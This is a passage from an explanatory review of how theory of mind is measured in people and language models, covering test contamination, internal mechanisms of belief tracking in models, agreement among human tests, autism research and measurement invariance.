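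Exposure does not guarantee a high score either. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. One of the six test sets that Shapira and colleagues used belongs to BIG-bench and asks what follows from sentences such as "John knows that Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen". GPT-4 scored 43% on it, well below the 63% it would have got by always giving the more common answer. It is not known whether GPT-4's training data included that set.

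Translating the tests is another precaution. In November 2023, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the faux pas test and two other story tests in both English and German (*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, 2026). They used German partly because the English originals were probably in the models' training data. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on the faux pas test. But translation offers limited protection, because a model trained on several languages may reuse an answer learned in one language when tested in another.

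Hu and colleagues describe a further problem they call "training away". A researcher publishes an item that a model fails, or submits it through the company's website. The company later trains the model on that item or others like it, and the model passes. The model seems to have improved, but its method is the same, as if someone had added another row to the table in the multiplication example.

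New items avoid ordinary contamination, but each one can end up in the training data as soon as a researcher uses it. For this reason, Ullman declined to publish a program for generating altered stories, and he apologised in a footnote for probably having caused the problem with the stories he did publish. A later model that passes the transparent popcorn bag test may therefore reason better about what people can see, or it may only have been trained on more stories about transparent bags.

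Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download, because the developer can't change a downloaded copy between tests. This stops the developer from training away failures during a study, although the next version may still have learned from the published items. The makers of Olmo2 and Pythia also release their training text, so researchers can search it for the items. But these models are less capable than the closed ones most people use.

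### What models do internally

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can test a hypothesis about how it reaches its answers, much as Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans. They predict what should happen if they change one step, then make the change and compare the result with the prediction.

Nikhil Prakash, Natalie Shapira and colleagues did this in 2025 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Shapira had led the Clever Hans study. They wrote simple stories in which two characters each do something to a different object. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob could not see Carla and the question is what he believes is in the cup, the right answer is that he does not know.

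They copied the model's internal activity from one story into another and checked whether the answer changed as their account predicted. They found that the model marks each character, object and content with a kind of index for its order in the story, such as first character or second object. At the word "beer", it stores the indices for Bob and the bottle together, tying all three items into a unit. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model uses their indices to find the matching unit, then goes back to the word "beer" to retrieve the answer. The researchers call each of these steps a lookback.

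When the story says that Bob can see Carla, the model creates another marker that links the observer to the person observed. It uses this marker to retrieve what Carla did and adds that to the information available for answering questions about Bob. The model therefore answers using a record of who has access to what.

This method is more than remembering the Sally–Anne answer, since it works with whichever names and contents the story supplies. It also resembles registration, the simpler substitute for belief that Butterfill and Apperly proposed. The stories are short and follow fixed templates, and most test whether a character knows something rather than whether the character holds a false belief.

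Other studies point towards general-purpose processes. Yuheng Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that altering as little as 0.001% of some models' parameters sharply reduced their theory of mind scores. The same change damaged the models' ability to locate information in a text and to understand language, so those parameters were not dedicated to theory of mind. Similarly, Sahin and colleagues found in 2026 that a model used largely the same components for beliefs, photographs and computer code.

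A pass still has some value as evidence when a model relies on general machinery. People also need memory and attention to answer the Sally–Anne question, and a process that keeps separate records for each character does part of what belief attribution requires. These findings make it unlikely that those models answered by memorisation alone. They are much weaker evidence that the models could work out a person's beliefs from hints, tone or past behaviour when no sentence states who saw what. The findings also come from open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and the leading closed models may work differently.

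### Current scores on the classic tests

Current frontier models match or outscore adults on standard written stories about false beliefs. GPT-4 scored 75% on Kosinski's tasks three years ago. By late 2025, the models that Tong and colleagues tested got close to full marks on most of the older kinds of question. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.7 outscored adults on the stories that needed no picture.

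Scores on nested beliefs depend more on how the researcher builds the items. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues used short stories followed by true-or-false statements. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4 did better than adults even on sixth-order inferences. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, from October 2026, the much newer GPT-6 Sol was right only about a third of the time on beliefs nested four deep. Guessing gets half of true-or-false statements right on average, and a reader may be able to judge some of them without working through every level.

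Most models score near the top of the classic tests, so these tests no longer rank them well. A gap of two or three percentage points may come from a few ambiguous items. A low score would still show that a model lacked something other models have had since 2025. A high score shows that a model can keep track of what characters know in short, explicit stories, but it doesn't show how the model does this or how far its method extends.

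## Whether different theory of mind tests agree with one another

If the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test both measure theory of mind, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Psychologists call such agreement between tests of the same construct convergent validity. They usually measure it with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that someone's score on one test does not help to predict their score on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other score exactly. The square of r is the share of the variation in scores that the two tests have in common, which is 9% when r is 0.3.

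Agreement between tests does not establish what they measure, since two story tests may agree only because people with large vocabularies do well on both. To rule that out, researchers also look for discriminant validity, which means that a test agrees more with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different abilities. When tests disagree, one of them may measure something else, or theory of mind may be a collection of separate abilities. The tests may also be too easy or too inconsistent to show a real connection.

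A correlation also depends on how test-takers differ. Nearly all adults understand that beliefs can be false. Suppose they all use that understanding on two tests, but some lose points on one because they read carelessly, and some lose points on the other because they don't know a word. The scores will hardly correlate, although both tests require theory of mind. A weak correlation is a good reason not to rank adults' theory of mind by either score, but it isn't evidence that they lack the ability.

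### Correlations among the human tests

Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave varied sets of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. Scores on the different tests barely correlated in any group. The adults' tasks included the Eyes Test and questions about second- and third-order beliefs, and the correlations between their scores ranged from −0.115 to 0.125, according to Montgomery and colleagues. Scores varied widely on every test, so the low correlations were not just a result of everyone getting full marks.

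Gernsbacher and Yergeau report an average correlation of 0.089 between the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test across 27 samples, so the two tests share less than 1% of their variation. The 99.9% confidence interval just includes zero (−0.001 to 0.178). The more usual 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.14, so the two tests are probably correlated, but very weakly.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau also list many studies in which other pairs of tests did not correlate significantly, such as the Eyes Test with the faux pas test and the Strange Stories with the animated shapes. These results are weaker evidence because significance depends on sample size. In a study of 50 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a study of that size can easily miss a real correlation of 0.2. Several of the studies they list had between 50 and 90 participants.

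Studies of children conflict on whether theory of mind tests agree with one another. Hayward and Homer found a correlation of only 0.06 between second-order false belief and the Strange Stories in 107 children aged 7 to 13. Montgomery and colleagues point out that some of these children had trouble understanding the stories, so the analysis used only some of the items. In 2016 Christopher Osterhaus and colleagues tested 466 children in grades 2 to 4 and found that higher-order false belief, the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test formed a single factor, which is a statistical summary of what several sets of scores have in common. The two studies used different versions of the tests and different age ranges, either of which could explain the conflict.

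The most favourable evidence on adults comes from *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024), a review of 273 studies. The review found 29 results on how the eight most common tests correlated with one another, 27 of which included a number. In 18 of those 27, at least one correlation reached 0.19, which is about the median in research on how people differ. Tests that correlate at 0.19 share less than 4% of their variation, so this is a low threshold. The two results without numbers both involved the Strange Stories test, and researchers may be more likely to leave out a correlation when it is small.

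### Unreliable tests and ceiling effects

Defenders of the tests can reply that poor measurement hides real agreement. A test is reliable to the extent that it gives consistent scores. One common measure, internal consistency, shows whether people who do well on some of a test's items also do well on the others. It normally runs from 0, when the scores are all noise, to 1, when they contain none. Noise in either test weakens the correlation between them, and a standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without it:

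true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test each had a reliability of 0.6, correcting for this would raise the average correlation from 0.089 to 0.089 / √(0.6 × 0.6), or about 0.15. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* (Tsui, Wong and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic values. Across 31 samples of people without a psychiatric diagnosis, the Eyes Test had an average reliability of 0.65. A revised version of the Strange Stories had a reliability of 0.63, but this comes from only one study. With these values, the corrected correlation is 0.14.

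By the same formula, the true correlation would be 0.5 if both tests had a reliability of only about 0.18. This defence of the agreement between the tests therefore requires accepting that their scores are too noisy to show much about any individual.

Montgomery and colleagues measured reliability in their own sample of 207 young adults. Reliability was 0.31 for a ten-item Eyes Test, 0.48 for the Strange Stories, 0.64 for the animated shapes and 0.69 for higher-order false belief. The table applies the formula to their correlations.

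| Pair of tests | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories and higher-order false belief | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Animated shapes and Strange Stories | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Animated shapes and higher-order false belief | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Eyes Test and higher-order false belief | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Eyes Test and Strange Stories | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Eyes Test and animated shapes | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Correction matters a good deal here. The correlation of 0.47 between the Strange Stories and higher-order false belief is substantial, and these are the two tests in the table that clearly require the test-taker to represent a view different from their own. But the correction formula magnifies chance error as well as the correlation. For the Eyes Test and the Strange Stories, the corrected value could plausibly lie between −0.15 and 0.57, so the data are too noisy to show how closely those two tests are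 related.

Tests can also be too easy. When most people score near the maximum, which psychologists call a ceiling effect, their ranking depends on small slips. In the studies that Yeung and colleagues reviewed, adults averaged 87% on the Strange Stories and 86% on the faux pas test, and about half of the 75 measures they examined had a ceiling effect on at least one part. Tests are also less reliable when scores are close together. Tsui and colleagues found that the Eyes Test was more reliable in samples whose scores were more spread out. The hinting task had a reliability of 0.71 among people with schizophrenia but only 0.55 among people without a diagnosis, who often get nearly everything right.

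These problems explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. When Yeung and colleagues corrected the 27 results for unreliability, the number that reached 0.19 rose only from 18 to 21. They concluded that unreliability cannot fully explain the weak links. Ceiling effects also probably don't explain the findings of Warnell and Redcay or of Montgomery and colleagues, since both teams reported wide variation on all their tests.

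### Shared factors and their causes

Some groups of tests agree. In *Silent Films and Strange Stories*, Devine and Hughes (2013) gave 230 children aged 8 to 13 the Strange Stories and a similar test that uses film clips instead of text. All the items fitted a single factor, and children's scores on it rose with age even after controlling for verbal ability and family affluence. In *Measuring theory of mind across middle childhood* (2016), the same researchers gave items from both tests to 460 children twice, a month apart. The children's relative positions on the shared factor were highly stable over the month, which would not happen if the scores were mostly noise.

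This is good evidence that the two tests measure something lasting. It is weaker evidence about theory of mind as a whole, because Devine and Hughes designed the film test as a counterpart to the Strange Stories. Two tests that both ask children to explain a character's behaviour are more likely to agree than a story test and a set of photographs.

Montgomery and colleagues attribute the factor they found to the story-like form of the tests that share it. Even the animated shapes fit this account. About a fifth of their participants described one film of moving triangles as a familiar prank, knocking on a door and running away, which required turning a series of movements into a story with characters and a plot. The Eyes Test shows a single moment and has no plot. It loaded on a second factor with a questionnaire about people's own skill at understanding others, but the two loaded in opposite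 directions, and Montgomery and colleagues consider that factor uninterpretable.

The blog post *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?* argues that weak correlations between the tests do not undermine them. Recognising an emotion in someone's eyes and spotting a social blunder are different skills, so they would be expected to vary separately, though each could still draw on an underlying social ability. The post also challenges some of the evidence that even false-belief tasks disagree. Of the three studies Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite as evidence of this, one concerned people with learning disabilities and another concerned ageing. In the third, the Sally–Anne and Smarties tasks did not correlate with each other, but each correlated with a different task involving hiding or deception.

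Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite two studies in which the Strange Stories and the faux pas test did not correlate significantly, particularly once the analysis accounted for language comprehension. The post, which describes these tests as the most closely related pair, wrongly says that Gernsbacher and Yergeau do not mention how well the two tests agree.

Physical fitness is a reasonable comparison for the post's main argument. Strength and flexibility are both part of fitness but can vary separately, so a test of how far someone can bend doesn't measure their overall fitness. If theory of mind is a similar collection of skills, researchers can keep all the tests but have to report what each one measures. A score on one test is not enough to show that a group lacks theory of mind or that a model has it.

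### The overlap with intelligence

*What is theory of mind?* (Navarro, 2022) tested whether theory of mind tests agree more with one another than with tests of intelligence. In the study, 203 adults in the United States took nine tests online. Three measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and three measured crystallized intelligence, which depends on acquired knowledge such as vocabulary.

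The other three were theory of mind tests: the Eyes Test, a set of stories in which someone says something that could upset another character, and the director task. In the director task, a cartoon figure stands behind a set of shelves and asks for objects. Some compartments are closed on his side, so he cannot see what is in them. If he asks for the small cup and the smallest one is in a closed compartment, the participant has to pick the smallest cup the figure can see. Participants were right on 59% of these trials, compared with 94% when no hidden object fitted the request.

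The three theory of mind tests correlated with one another at only 0.17 to 0.24. They correlated more strongly, at 0.32 to 0.41, with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of abstract figures. The three tests of acquired knowledge correlated with one another at 0.43 to 0.66. Unreliability does not explain the difference. When corrected for unreliability using Navarro's reliability estimates, the correlations are 0.25 to 0.33 among the theory of mind tests and 0.43 to 0.54 between those tests and Raven's matrices.

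A partial correlation estimates how far two tests, A and B, agree among people who score the same on a third test, C:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

The Eyes Test and the upsetting stories correlated at 0.24 with each other, and at 0.41 and 0.33 respectively with Raven's matrices. Controlling for Raven's scores, their partial correlation is (0.24 − 0.41 × 0.33) / √(0.83 × 0.89), or about 0.12. The partial correlations for the other two pairs of tests are 0.04 and 0.08. Whatever Raven's matrices measure could therefore explain most of the weak agreement among these tests.

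Navarro also compared several factor models. One that treated the theory of mind tests as tests of fluid intelligence fitted the data about as well as one that gave them a separate factor. The model with the separate factor at first produced correlations between factors that were above 1, which is impossible, so Navarro let the Eyes Test count towards fluid intelligence too. None of the models fitted very well.

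Navarro concluded that theory of mind is not a single ability, but is distinct from intelligence. The data support the first conclusion, in that these three tests do not measure one ability. They give less support to the second, because a statistical model without a separate factor for theory of mind fit almost as well. It is also possible that the social skills themselves are separate, and that the tests correlate with Raven's matrices only because all of them require people to keep several pieces of information in mind.

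### What researchers can correlate in models

When people take two theory of mind tests, each participant provides a pair of scores, and researchers can correlate the scores across participants. A single model provides only one pair, which is too few to calculate a correlation. Researchers have to get more pairs, and what the correlation means depends on where those pairs come from.

Running two tests many times on the same model is easiest, but correlating the scores across runs is a poor way to check whether the tests agree. Repeated runs, such as Strachan and colleagues' fifteen runs of each test, show how much a score fluctuates. Correlating them would be like testing one person fifteen times and checking whether she did well on the Strange Stories on the same days she did well on the faux pas test. The runs differ mainly because the model picks its words partly at random. If the tests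 take place in separate chats, their chance errors should be unrelated, so the correlation should be close to zero even if both tests measure theory of mind perfectly.

Comparing many models is closer to the human studies, but models vary far more in general ability than the adults in a typical psychology study, which can inflate the correlation between tests. Suppose that three weak models score 30%, 35% and 40% on one test and 35%, 40% and 35% on another. Three strong models score 85%, 90% and 95% on the first test and 90%, 95% and 90% on the second. Within each group of three, the correlation is zero. Across all six models it is 0.99, because the strong models score higher than the weak ones on both tests. A chemistry or arithmetic test would probably correlate with both tests nearly as well.

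Pooling people of very different ages can have a similar effect. In *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, the Eyes Test correlated with the Strange Stories at 0.42 in a combined group of 89 children and adults, far above the average of 0.089. But the Eyes Test also correlated at 0.35 with control stories about physical events, which do not require theory of mind. The adults did much better than the children on the Eyes Test, so general maturity may account for part of both correlations.

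Navarro's design suggests that researchers could give the same models non-social tests of similar length and difficulty, then check whether the theory of mind tests still agree after controlling for those scores. They could also compare only models of similar overall strength, but ceiling effects would return because frontier models now score near the top of most of the classic tests. Models are also less independent of one another than people are. Twenty versions of one company's model may share most of their training, so they provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated people.

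Unreliability is easier to overcome with models, because a model doesn't get tired. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable a test becomes when a researcher makes it k times longer with items of the same quality:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

A test with a reliability of 0.6 would reach about 0.94 if it were ten times longer. Few people would complete a test with 360 pairs of eyes, but a model can answer thousands of questions. If the results of two long tests still disagree across models, noise is unlikely to be the reason.

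The remaining option is to correlate items within one model. This requires two tests whose items can be matched one to one by logical structure. A high correlation would mean that the model treats equivalent problems alike.

### One problem in two settings

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) built a pair of tests like this. They take "theory" literally, so that having a theory of mind means having a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. The model should be coherent, meaning that it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be abstract, so that it works the same way in different settings. It should also be consistent, so that its predictions of actions from mental states fit its inferences about mental states from actions. Muchovej and colleagues don't require the model to resemble a human one.

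In the first setting, ContainerWorld, a character called Jason stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket is about 50 steps away in the opposite corner. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside them, and his beliefs about what each one holds may be wrong. He likes at least one of the two fruits. The question is which container he will open.

Their second setting, MovieWorld, keeps this structure but replaces distance with time. The character is at a foreign film festival where one two-hour film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each film is action, romance or action-romance. The character has beliefs about each film's genre and likes at least one genre. Waiting for the later film corresponds to walking to the basket.

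The team tested every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents, 243 in each setting, and recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to each answer. They compared these probabilities with the predictions of a simple program that weighs beliefs, desires and costs as people are thought to, and of versions that ignore one or more of these. GPT-4o matched the full program best in both settings, though less closely in MovieWorld. A conventional test would count this as a success.

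Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether the model's answers in ContainerWorld predicted its answers to the equivalent questions in MovieWorld. Some questions asked the model to predict a character's action, while others gave the action and asked what the character believed, what he wanted, or both.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the settings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
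| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Belief | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desire | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Belief and desire together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

If an AI system relied on a single abstract model of minds, the correlations should be close to 1. Only those for belief inferences came close to that. Random word choice cannot explain the low correlations, because the team read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers.

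The two settings are not quite equivalent. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges can take just the apple from a box that holds both, but someone who likes action films and dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance, and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. A reader who reasons perfectly in ContainerWorld will send Jason to the basket in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. If she reasons the same way about films but prefers a pure film to a mixed one, she will have the character wait in 6. Her answers in the two settings will then correlate at only 0.78, even though there is nothing wrong with her theory of mind. GPT-4o's correlation is much lower, at 0.48, so the design flaw probably explains only part of the shortfall.

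The very low figure for desires may have another explanation. If Jason opens the nearby box believing that it holds both fruits, his choice is almost no evidence of which he likes. Any answer then depends on how common it is to dislike apples or oranges. Disliking apples need not be as common as disliking action films, so a good reasoner could give different answers in the two settings.

Muchovej and colleagues tested consistency, the last of the three properties, in two ways. For the stricter check, they used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer about beliefs and desires, given its own predictions of actions, and compared this with what it did infer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a mental state after seeing an action, based on how likely that state makes the action and how likely the state was to begin with. For the more lenient check, they gave GPT-4o a belief or desire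 it had inferred from an action and tested whether it would then predict that action. For example, if GPT-4o says that Jason crossed the room because he dislikes oranges, it should also predict that a Jason who dislikes oranges will cross the room. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect consistency they required on both checks, in both settings.

This failure is harder to explain by differences between fruit and films, since each check stays within one setting. It also suggests that GPT-4o did not use a single model of minds to reason in both directions. But it does not show that the model's predictions and inferences are "unrelated", as Muchovej and colleagues call them, because they could be related without being perfectly consistent. It is also unclear how close to perfectly consistent people would be on the same questions.

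In November 2024, the team tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o because it was then regarded as the most advanced widely available model. They expected other models to perform similarly but tested none, so their result is not evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. Their method would suit those models well. If the fruit and film settings have entered the training data, a researcher can write a third with the same logic. Adding a setting without any minds, such as a delivery program that chooses between two warehouses using out-of-date stock lists, would also show whether any agreement was specific to beliefs and desires.

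## Whether a test measures the same thing in different populations

Two tests that agree closely among non-autistic adults may still measure something different in autistic adults or in a language model. Yet theory of mind research mostly compares groups, such as autistic and non-autistic people, older and younger children, and now models and people. These comparisons assume that the same score reflects the same ability in both groups.

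### Known-group comparison and the charge of circularity

Psychologists often check a new test by giving it to groups they already believe differ in what it measures, which is called known-group comparison. For instance, people in treatment for depression should score higher on a new depression questionnaire than other people do. That difference would be useful evidence for the questionnaire because doctors diagnosed the patients without using it.

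No diagnosis independently identifies people who have less theory of mind. Clinicians diagnose autism from difficulties with social communication and from restricted or repetitive behaviour, and someone could have both for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. Test-makers who validate a test by showing that autistic people score lower on it are assuming that autistic people have less theory of mind, and much of the evidence for that assumption is autistic people's low scores on earlier tests. Critics call this circular, because the same low scores are used to support both the tests and the claim about autism.

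A theory and a test can reasonably support each other as long as some result could count against them. The philosopher Travis LaCroix argued in 2026 that theory of mind research in autism no longer meets this condition. When autistic people passed a task, he writes, researchers called it too simple and made a harder one. When findings contradicted the theory, they widened the definition of theory of mind to include eye contact, joint attention or social motivation. He calls the research "degenerating", a term from the philosophy of science for a theory that researchers keep adjusting to fit contrary findings and that no longer makes risky predictions.

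Making a harder test is also a normal response when most people pass the old one, and the new test can produce evidence against the theory. Happé's Strange Stories, for example, tested the prediction that autistic people who passed the false-belief tasks would have trouble with subtler stories. Later studies mostly didn't confirm this, so LaCroix is right that the evidence is weak, but he goes too far if he means that no result could count against the theory.

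### Other groups who score low

For nearly two decades, Baron-Cohen and his colleagues held that poor performance on these tests was unique to autism. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list many other groups of children who are more likely to fail false-belief tasks, including those with specific language impairment, Williams syndrome, cerebral palsy or epilepsy, and children who are blind or deaf. One study they cite found that children with Down's syndrome are also more likely to fail, although a group of such children had done well in 1985. Among children with no diagnosis, those with fewer siblings or from poorer families fail more often. Baron-Cohen has since acknowledged that the difficulty "may not be specific" to autistic people.

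Adults with quite different conditions also score lower on theory of mind tests. *Theory of Mind and Empathy in Adults With Epilepsy* combined five studies of generalised epilepsy and found that patients scored an average of 0.42 standard deviations below healthy adults. *Performance in emotion recognition and theory of mind tasks in social anxiety* found a difference of 0.44 across eight studies of social anxiety disorder, though the results varied widely and in one study, which used the faux pas test, patients did better. *Mentalizing impairments in somatic symptom disorder* reports a difference of 0.58 across nine studies of people with distressing physical symptoms.

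Low scores in so many groups are a serious problem for the idea that a lack of theory of mind explains what is distinctive about autism. They are less of a problem for the tests, because some of these groups may really have more trouble understanding minds. But they also mean that a test can pass a known-group comparison too easily. People who are ill, anxious or on medication tend to do worse on many tasks that take concentration, so a lower average in a clinical group is weak evidence about which ability a test measures.

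Results also depend on the comparison group. *Meta-Analyses Comparing Theory of Mind Abilities of Individuals with Autism* (1998) combined studies of autistic people, people with intellectual disabilities and typically developing children. The size of the differences between groups varied with the cause of the intellectual disability, the participants' ages and how researchers had matched the groups. The difference found in 1985 between autistic children and children with Down's syndrome might therefore have been larger or smaller with another comparison group.

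### Original results and replications

Other teams that repeated the studies mostly found smaller differences than the ones that made the tests famous. Researchers express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The table shows Gernsbacher and Yergeau's figures for two tests, where a minus sign means autistic people scored lower.

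| Test | Original *d* | Replications, pooled *d* | 99.9% interval for the replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories | −1.70 | −0.23 | −0.48 to 0.02 |
| Picture sequencing | −1.71 | −0.04 | −0.69 to 0.61 |

The evidence on the Strange Stories is much firmer than the evidence on picture sequencing. Even the 99.9% interval for the original Strange Stories studies, −2.46 to −0.93, does not overlap the one for the replications. The interval for picture sequencing is wide enough to include a moderate difference in either direction. In the original picture study, typically developing children also got fewer than half of the "mechanical" sequences right, such as a rock rolling down a hill, although Baron-Cohen and colleagues considered these the simplest.

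Gernsbacher and Yergeau suggest that small samples may be the cause, since many of the early studies had between 10 and 21 autistic participants. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference must reach about 0.64 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true difference is 0.23, a study of that size can reach significance only by overestimating it nearly threefold, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. But the gap between −1.70 and −0.23 is about six times its standard error, too large for chance alone to explain, so the early and later studies probably also differed in whom they tested or how they tested them.

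Matthew Lerner, a psychologist who studies autism, gives this kind of explanation in The Transmitter's *‘Theory of mind’ in autism*. He says that as the people diagnosed with autism become more varied and the tests more specific, "your effect size melts away". If he is right, the original finding may have been roughly right about the autistic people who took part in the 1980s and 1990s but wrong about many who would be diagnosed today.

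### The group differences that remain

Meta-analyses covering more tests still find sizeable differences. *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery* (Loth, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) compares a representative meta-analysis from each of the main areas of autism research. Theory of mind had the largest differences, with *d* between 0.8 and 1.1, while *d* was about 0.5 for planning and self-control and 0.2 or less for brain anatomy. The theory of mind differences were also about twice those found in epilepsy or social anxiety. But small early studies can inflate a meta-analysis's estimate, and an average over many tests can hide a test on which the groups hardly differ.

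Even a large average difference leaves a great deal of overlap. Loth and colleagues calculate that when *d* is 1, 48% of autistic people score within one standard deviation of the non-autistic average, as do 68% of non-autistic people. A test would need a *d* of about 1.66 to classify 80% of each group correctly. Loth and colleagues also found that over 95% of studies left out the words "on average" when summarising their results. Without those words, "Autistic people have deficits in theory of mind" reads as a claim about every autistic person, which a *d* of 1 doesn't support.

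The difference may also depend on whether a test asks a direct question. *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?* reports that autistic and non-autistic adults scored almost the same on the Strange Stories, at 13.3 and 13.6 (*d* = −0.15). In the same study, an eye-tracking task with matched true-belief controls gave some evidence that the groups differed in how readily they followed a character's belief without being asked. The study had 62 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference on the stories.

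Frith and Baron-Cohen told The Transmitter that they still believe autistic people have difficulty with theory of mind, and that this shapes their social behaviour. Frith now thinks it may be impossible to design one test that all autistic people fail. She wants approaches that allow for differences between individuals.

Long, Catmur and Bird (2025) assessed the theory and its tests in *Psychological Review*. According to *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, a summary by the Centre for Research in Autism and Education in London, they concluded that no existing account adequately explains theory of mind in autism. They found that the claims are unclear about how autistic people differ, and that the evidence contradicts the statement that autistic people "lack" theory of mind. Programmes based on the theory that try to teach autistic people to understand minds have had limited success.

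In their Mind-space framework, Long and colleagues propose that understanding someone involves more than working out a single belief or desire. An observer also needs to know how minds vary, for example in how trusting or forgetful people are, and where the person they are observing falls in that range. Under this framework, autistic and non-autistic people could each misread the other without either group lacking the ability to understand others.

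One criticism of theory of mind tests is that a given score might mean different things in different groups, because some of the tests also require people to identify emotions. This is harder for people with alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own emotions. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, but many don't have it. If it lowers scores on a test such as the Eyes Test, a person with alexithymia will score lower than someone without it who has equal theory of mind, and the autistic group will have a lower average even if autism itself makes no difference.

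### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a formal condition for comparing groups fairly. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take their definition from the statistician William Meredith:

F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

Here X is a test-taker's score, and F is its distribution, which gives the probability of scoring at or below any value. The vertical line means "given". The equation means that a researcher who knows someone's ability can't predict their score any better by also knowing their group. Groups can still have different average scores, as long as the difference comes entirely from ability.

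A simple model of a single test item shows how the condition can fail:

X = intercept + loading × ability + error

The loading is how much an item's score rises with each unit of ability. The intercept is the score expected at zero ability, so it reflects how easy the item is for reasons other than ability. The error is the unpredictable variation from one answer to the next. If the intercept or loading differs between groups, the same ability produces different scores.

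Suppose two groups, A and B, take a test of 20 one-point items, and both have an ability of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The items use idioms unfamiliar to group B, which lowers that group's intercepts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 6 | 6 |
| Loading | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Intercept | 0.3 | 0 |
| Expected score per item | 0.3 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |
| Expected total | 18 | 12 |

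A researcher who assumes that group A's intercept applies to everyone will solve 0.6 = 0.3 + 0.1 × ability and conclude that group B has an ability of 3, half its real value. The test still works well within each group. A member of group B with an ability of 7 can expect 14 points, two more than a member with an ability of 6, and one extra unit of ability also adds two points in group A. The test could therefore be reliable and agree with other tests in both groups, but the comparison between the groups would still be wrong.

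Statistics alone can't always reveal the problem. In this example, lowering every intercept by 0.3 has the same effect on the scores as lowering everyone's ability by 3. If the idioms affected only five of the items, those five would stand out as unusually hard for group B. When they affect every item equally, the researcher needs outside evidence, such as group B also scoring 18 on a version in plain words. For autistic people, language is the best-studied demand that could lower the intercepts.

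Brain imaging might show whether two groups reach their answers in the same way. Happé told The Transmitter that researchers had expected autistic people who pass theory of mind tests to use different brain areas, and "we haven't really found that". Some imaging studies did find differences, for example when people judged ironic remarks. Long and colleagues consider such scans too hard to interpret, because some studies find brain differences without any difference in performance.

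### Intercepts and loadings in language models

GPT-4's 2023 result on the faux pas test looks like a lowered intercept. Rewording the question removed all its errors without changing its ability, so the original wording had lowered its score in a way that it did not for most people. Training on published test items instead raises a model's intercept on familiar stories, without necessarily improving its understanding of minds.

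Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should not interpret a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait until they have checked for measurement invariance. The test items may relate to the trait differently in models, they argue, or the trait may have no counterpart in models. They compare interpreting scores without this check to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

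Sühr and colleagues take their worked example from personality testing. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60. When the researchers gave the questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in answers that open-mindedness accounts for, which is 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4. In GPT-4, the item's loading on neuroticism was almost as high, at 0.24. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time.

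This is one item and one old model, but a larger study found something similar. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three OpenAI models. The people's answers mostly grouped as the theory of personality predicts, although the statistical fit was mediocre. The equivalent analysis of GPT-3.5 produced correlations above 1, which are impossible, and the one for GPT-4 never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo could not be analysed because its answers to some items never varied.

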